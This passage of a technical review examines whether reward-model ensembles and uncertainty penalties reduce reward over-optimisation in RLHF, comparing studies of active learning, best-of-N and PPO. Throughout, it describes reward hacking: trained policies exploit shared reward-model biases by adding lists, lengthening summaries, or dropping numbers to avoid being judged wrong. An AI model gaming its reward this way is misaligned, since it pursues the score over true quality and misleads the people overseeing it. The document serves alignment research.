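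Each round took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels, but a small one if a person spends five minutes on each comparison. The result is also weak evidence about ensembles, because the entropy of a language model's responses measures how varied they are, not uncertainty about which is better.

### Why the results conflict

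Poor uncertainty estimates explain some of the failures. When Shin and colleagues kept the selection rule fixed and changed only the source of uncertainty, ensembles did much better than dropout, as they did in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks. Gleave and Irving attribute their negative result mainly to their ensemble, whose members' disagreement was only weakly correlated with its error.

Melo and colleagues tested whether the type of uncertainty matters by replacing mutual information with total entropy while keeping the score for new prompts. The method did much worse. This result, which used real human labels, supports the argument against the 50:50 rule. However, total entropy varies much more between pairs than mutual information does, and this may account for part of the difference, because at the same β total entropy could outweigh the score for new prompts.

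Dwaracherla et al. and Melikidze et al. both found that the rule for choosing pairs matters even when the ensemble stays the same. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in the first study but worse than random choice in the second, most likely because the labels served different purposes. Comparing two strong responses helps a reward model pick the best of 100, but it gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

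Melo and colleagues also tested the effect of redundancy separately, by running their method with and without the score for new prompts. Redundancy is a more plausible explanation for their own BALD results than for Gleave and Irving's results. BALD could fill a batch with comparisons of the same few prompts, but Gleave and Irving chose each pair from a new random set of 16, which would rarely contain the same prompt twice.

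Melo and colleagues saved labels with human data, and Oh and colleagues saved none with model judges, so simulated labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated labels were about as noisy as human ones. Two labels for the same pair agreed about 62% of the time, compared with the 60–75% that Melo and colleagues cite for people. But the simulator followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which may make its preferences easier to learn than people's. None of these language model studies tested the same rule on the same pairs with both simulated and human labels, though in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks the benefit disappeared when crowdworkers provided the labels.

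Beating random choice doesn't show that the uncertainty is calibrated, because choosing pairs, like choosing which verdicts to check, requires only a useful ranking. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore separately scored the probability that the reward model gave to several labels jointly. The ensemble did much better than a single network on this measure, although the two were about equal at predicting one label at a time. Failing to beat random choice doesn't prove that the uncertainty is poor either, because, as Gleave and Irving point out, no rule can do much better than chance if all the pairs in a pool are about equally informative.

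A team that uses active learning still needs labels for a separate random sample of pairs to fit a temperature or an acceptance threshold, because pairs chosen for their uncertainty are not typical.

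## Does discounting uncertain rewards stop over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation occurs when training against a reward model, or using it to select responses, keeps raising the model's scores while the true quality of the responses falls. In experiments from 2023 to 2026, discounting uncertain rewards often delayed or reduced over-optimisation but did not reliably stop it. Much of the benefit of ensembles came from averaging their members' scores, and few experiments could show that the uncertainty estimates had identified the overrated responses.

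### Why optimisation is the hardest test

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all responses correctly, but one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a higher score than any response without it. A calibration test on 10,000 random pairs would include about 20 such responses, which could change the ECE by at most about 0.002. Best-of-N sampling would select a response with the trick 0.2% of the time from two responses, 63% of the time from 1,000 and almost always from 12,500. RLHF can make the problem worse, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common, so a trick that was rare at the start can end up in most responses.

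Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate is reliable on the responses that optimisation selects. To prevent over-optimisation, the estimate has to be high on the few responses whose scores are too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how selection inflates scores on summaries of Reddit posts. When one of their 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the better of two summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 1.31, while models from other pretraining runs gave it 1.16. When it picked the best of 64, the scores were 2.88 and 2.35, so the gap more than tripled.

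### Four rules that choose different responses

Suppose five reward models score four responses to one prompt, with their offsets already removed. The lower quartile of each response's five scores is the second-lowest score.

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 6, 2, 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
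| C | 4, 5, 4, 2, 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 5 |

The mean picks A, although two models give it low rewards. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest reward, picks B. The variance penalty picks C, and the lower quartile picks D because it ignores a single low reward. If the fifth model's low reward for D reflects a real fault, picking D is a mistake, but if that reward is wrong, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty have rejected a good answer.

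Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the first three rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula:

discounted reward = −β log( average of exp(−rᵢ / β) ),

where rᵢ is each member's reward and β sets the degree of caution. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest reward when β is close to zero. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

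The variance penalty can be too large when the rewards are not Gaussian, and five rewards rarely are. With β = 1, the formula gives response A a reward of 2.3, while the variance penalty gives it 0.6. That is lower than any member's reward, so no weighted average of the five could produce it. Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on lower quantiles when extreme rewards are common.

The multiplier on the variance also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which is standard in RLHF and penalises moving away from the starting model. That would leave one fewer number to tune, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. A KL coefficient of 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues. Setting β to that value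 would make the variance multiplier 50, whereas they used values such as 0.1.

The proposal also needs a calibrated variance, and with only five members, sampling error alone is typically about 71% of the variance.

### A mistake that every member makes

A further response, E, is long and confident but misses the question. All five models have learned to favour long answers, so each gives it a reward of 9, though its true quality is 1. The mean, the lowest reward and the lower quartile are all 9. The penalised reward is also 9 because the variance is zero, so every rule picks E.

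A larger penalty would not help, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

### The early dispute about ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, instead of people, to label responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels. The ensemble had five members with the same pretraining and data but different random seeds. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

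They first tested best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the responses that ensembles chose scored up to about 30% higher on the gold model than those single models chose when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean still led to over-optimisation, but they found none with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty.

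They then trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced the final quality considerably.

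These results may overstate how well discounting works with human preferences. Random label flips favour no particular style, so they don't give the ensemble members a shared bias. People's choices can be biased towards a style, and every member trained on them can learn that bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, using human preferences for Reddit summaries and chat. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting model. Each ensemble has five members with 3 billion parameters each.

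| Ensemble and rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Chat, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Shared pretraining, lowest | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
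| Separate pretraining, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining helped on both tasks, but the cautious rules did no better than the mean, except with smaller reward models on summaries, where they were slightly ahead. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging more varied models rather than penalising their disagreement.

RLHF was a harder test. The next table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to chat responses after the language model was trained against reward models with 220 million parameters. A lower KL coefficient lets the language model move further from its starting point.

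| Ensemble and rule | KL coefficient 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.35 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 0.64 | 1.70 | 1.34 |

Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score under every rule. The drop was smaller for the ensemble whose reward models were pretrained separately, but subtracting the standard deviation lowered that ensemble's score. Larger reward models also helped. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles' scores kept rising even with the penalty at 0.025.

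The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted PaLM-2 model as a judge and found more over-optimisation with it.

They then looked for exploits that every ensemble member rewarded. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but after training against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the model's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

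The two papers agree that ensembles beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues found that discounting uncertain rewards could eliminate over-optimisation when a gold model supplied the labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it could not with human labels. The exploits that ensemble members share are strong evidence for Eisenstein and colleagues' view, because they show how an ensemble can fail while its members agree.

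### Bayesian penalties in best-of-N sampling

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace-based penalty on a 70-million-parameter reward model, subtracting from each reward a multiple of its standard deviation or variance. They used the same kind of gold model as Coste and colleagues, and chose among up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Both penalties gave better results, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when there were fewer responses. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to an ensemble improved it further.

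Uncertainty about a prompt's offset, which added 9 to each reward's variance in the earlier example, may explain part of the variance penalty's advantage. Suppose two responses have further variances of 0.25 and 1. The shared 9 cancels in the difference between their variance penalties. It doesn't cancel under the standard deviation, where the penalties, before multiplication by the penalty's coefficient, differ by 0.12 with the offset (3.04 and 3.16) and by 0.5 without it (0.5 and 1).

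The penalty for ensembles assumes that the members' uncertainties are independent, so it is too small when they share errors. It also ignores disagreement between the members' average predictions. Tuning the penalty's multiplier can correct its overall size, but can't account for how the correlation between members' errors varies from one response to another.

### A reward model with its own uncertainty

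Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reward. The model assumes that rewards are Gaussian and independent, and learns both numbers from ordinary preference pairs. It measures a response's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of earlier responses:

overlap = √( 2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²) ) × exp( −(μ − μ′)² / (4(σ² + σ′²)) ).

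The training reward is μ minus 10 times the average overlap. Sun and colleagues used reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 language model. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen's responses with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Training steps to peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 896 | 50.3% |
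| Ensemble mean minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic model with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely improved peak quality, if at all. The new method delayed the decline and also improved peak quality. Removing its penalty gave roughly the same result as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so the gain came from the penalty. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 50 prevented the language model from learning a stable strategy.

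It is less clear that the penalty works by detecting uncertain rewards. Suppose σ is 1 for every response and all earlier responses have a mean reward of 0. New responses with means of 0, 2 and 4 have overlaps of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. After the penalty, their rewards are −10, −4.1 and 2.6. The response with the most unusual score gets the smallest penalty, even if that score is high only by mistake. The penalty also widens the gap between the first and last rewards from 4 to 12.6.

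In real training σ varies and earlier rewards are spread out, so the effect would be less extreme. But Sun and colleagues found that using σ as the penalty worked worse than using overlap. The benefit may therefore come partly from changing the spacing of the rewards.

Their uncertainty tests leave the same doubt. Average overlap was higher on maths, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on familiar chat, but it would also be high on a dataset whose responses all get similar rewards, whether or not those rewards were wrong.

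### How much can a limited search exploit?

Afrin and Shihab connect shared errors to the number of responses searched. If v describes the variance of the ensemble's average error on a prompt, then the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates its chosen response, apart from any constant offset, is at most

√(2v log K),

where K is the number of responses. For the earlier ensemble of five with an error correlation of 0.8, v is 0.84. The limit is 2.4 for 32 responses and 4.0 for 12,500. With independent errors, v would be 0.2 and the limit for 32 responses would be 1.2.

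The result assumes that large errors are at least about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. A reward model with a rare but very large error, like the trick in the opening example, can break that assumption. For searches that adapt to earlier scores, the result holds only if the errors stay within the same limits at each step. RLHF may violate this condition as the language model learns to exploit the reward model.

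Afrin and Shihab tested several rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where they could check answers exactly. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. For 44 problems, at least one solution was correct. The ensemble mean picked a correct solution for 12 of these problems, the lowest reward and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 13, and the best single model did so for 9.

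The cautious rules therefore gained one problem out of 120 over the mean, too few to show a difference. Across all possible panels, averaging five members instead of using one raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced the inflation of the selected scores. The weak generator and single task limit how far these results apply, but the results agree with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that averaging accounts for most of an ensemble's benefit.

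### Is it the uncertainty or the distance?

An uncertainty penalty can reduce over-optimisation without identifying any errors in the rewards. Suppose a method sets the uncertainty of every response to half its reward. Subtracting it halves every reward, which has the same effect on the optimal language model as doubling the KL coefficient. Training would keep the model closer to its starting point, and quality might fall later or not at all, even though the uncertainty estimate contained no information beyond the reward itself.

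Comparing methods at several KL coefficients partly controls for how much each method slows training. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious ensemble rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every coefficient they tried. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained ensembles gave higher quality at a given distance from the starting model. The ensembles therefore did more than slow training down. But the comparison with a single model combines the benefits of averaging and caution, so it can't show that errors were identified by disagreement between the ensemble's members.

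Best-of-N sampling gives a cleaner comparison between the mean and a penalty because, by the usual formula, the distance from the starting model depends only on the number of responses sampled. When Coste and colleagues' variance penalty avoided over-optimisation that the mean did not, a shorter distance could not explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that disagreement contained useful information, though it comes from artificial labels.

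Even at the same distance, a penalty may help only because it favours ordinary responses. To test for this, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares best-of-N selection by reward alone, by low uncertainty alone and by both, on maths and reasoning problems. If low uncertainty alone works as well as the combination, the reward adds little and the gain may come from choosing familiar solutions. Another useful control would be to shuffle the penalties among responses to the same prompt. Shuffling keeps their sizes but breaks any link with error, so a real uncertainty estimate should do better than the shuffled one.

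Some uncertainty penalties are themselves measures of distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives one by assuming that a linear reward model's errors are limited on the starting model's responses. The largest possible error on a new response then grows with

√( hᵀΣ⁻¹h ),

where h contains the response's features and Σ describes how those features vary among the starting model's responses. Measuring h from the average response turns this into a distance from typical behaviour. A change of 4 units counts as 2 along a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but as 20 along one with a standard deviation of 0.2. Here the choice between "uncertainty" and "distance" is a false one. Whether the penalty is a good guide to error still has to be tested with labels.

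Another method considers which responses training reinforces, as well as how far the language model moves. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many RLHF algorithms make a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it is below. They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse that decision:

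Δ = |reward − average reward| / distance of the response's features from the group average.

The method then multiplies each update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. Suppose two responses each score 1 point above average, but their features are 2 and 10 units from the group average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.05, the updates keep 90% and 50% of their size, respectively. With ε at 0.2, the second multiplier is −1, so training makes that response less likely despite its high reward.

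Ono and colleagues report that their method had the highest win rate in most settings, including comparisons with a variance-penalised ensemble. The method treats all changes of equal size to the final layer as equally plausible, regardless of the training data. It can therefore reduce over-optimisation without a calibrated estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and its success is no evidence that such an estimate is accurate.

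Discounting has also worked outside language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that giving uncertain rewards less weight reduced reward-hacking incidents by 93.6% in simple grid worlds. Multiplying Bradley–Terry rewards by a weight would need more care because their zero point is arbitrary. For example, halving a reward of −2 raises it to −1.

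### Can a cautious start make later training worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping a model close to its original behaviour can increase later reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO using coefficients of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where higher values keep the model closer to the original. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems, using the average reward from three Qwen3-1.7B models as the training signal. Their measure of damage, based on how far growth in the reward exceeded growth in accuracy, rose with the coefficient, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

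The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Three unrelated results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also depended on the first-stage coefficient, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a cautious start.

The damage measure is also a problem, because it divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant and counts only periods when reward growth exceeds accuracy growth. In the least conservative run, reward growth minus accuracy growth reached about −3 million, as would happen if accuracy started at zero and later rose to about 36%. The measure would then record almost no damage for that run, regardless of how its reward changed.

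The results also fit poorly with Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion that conservative training makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. Entropy was nearly the same in all three versions, and the more conservative versions' responses were closer to that data. Disagreement among the reward models still rose, from 1.80 to 2.09. The second stage did not penalise this disagreement, so the experiment does not test whether discounting would have prevented the damage.
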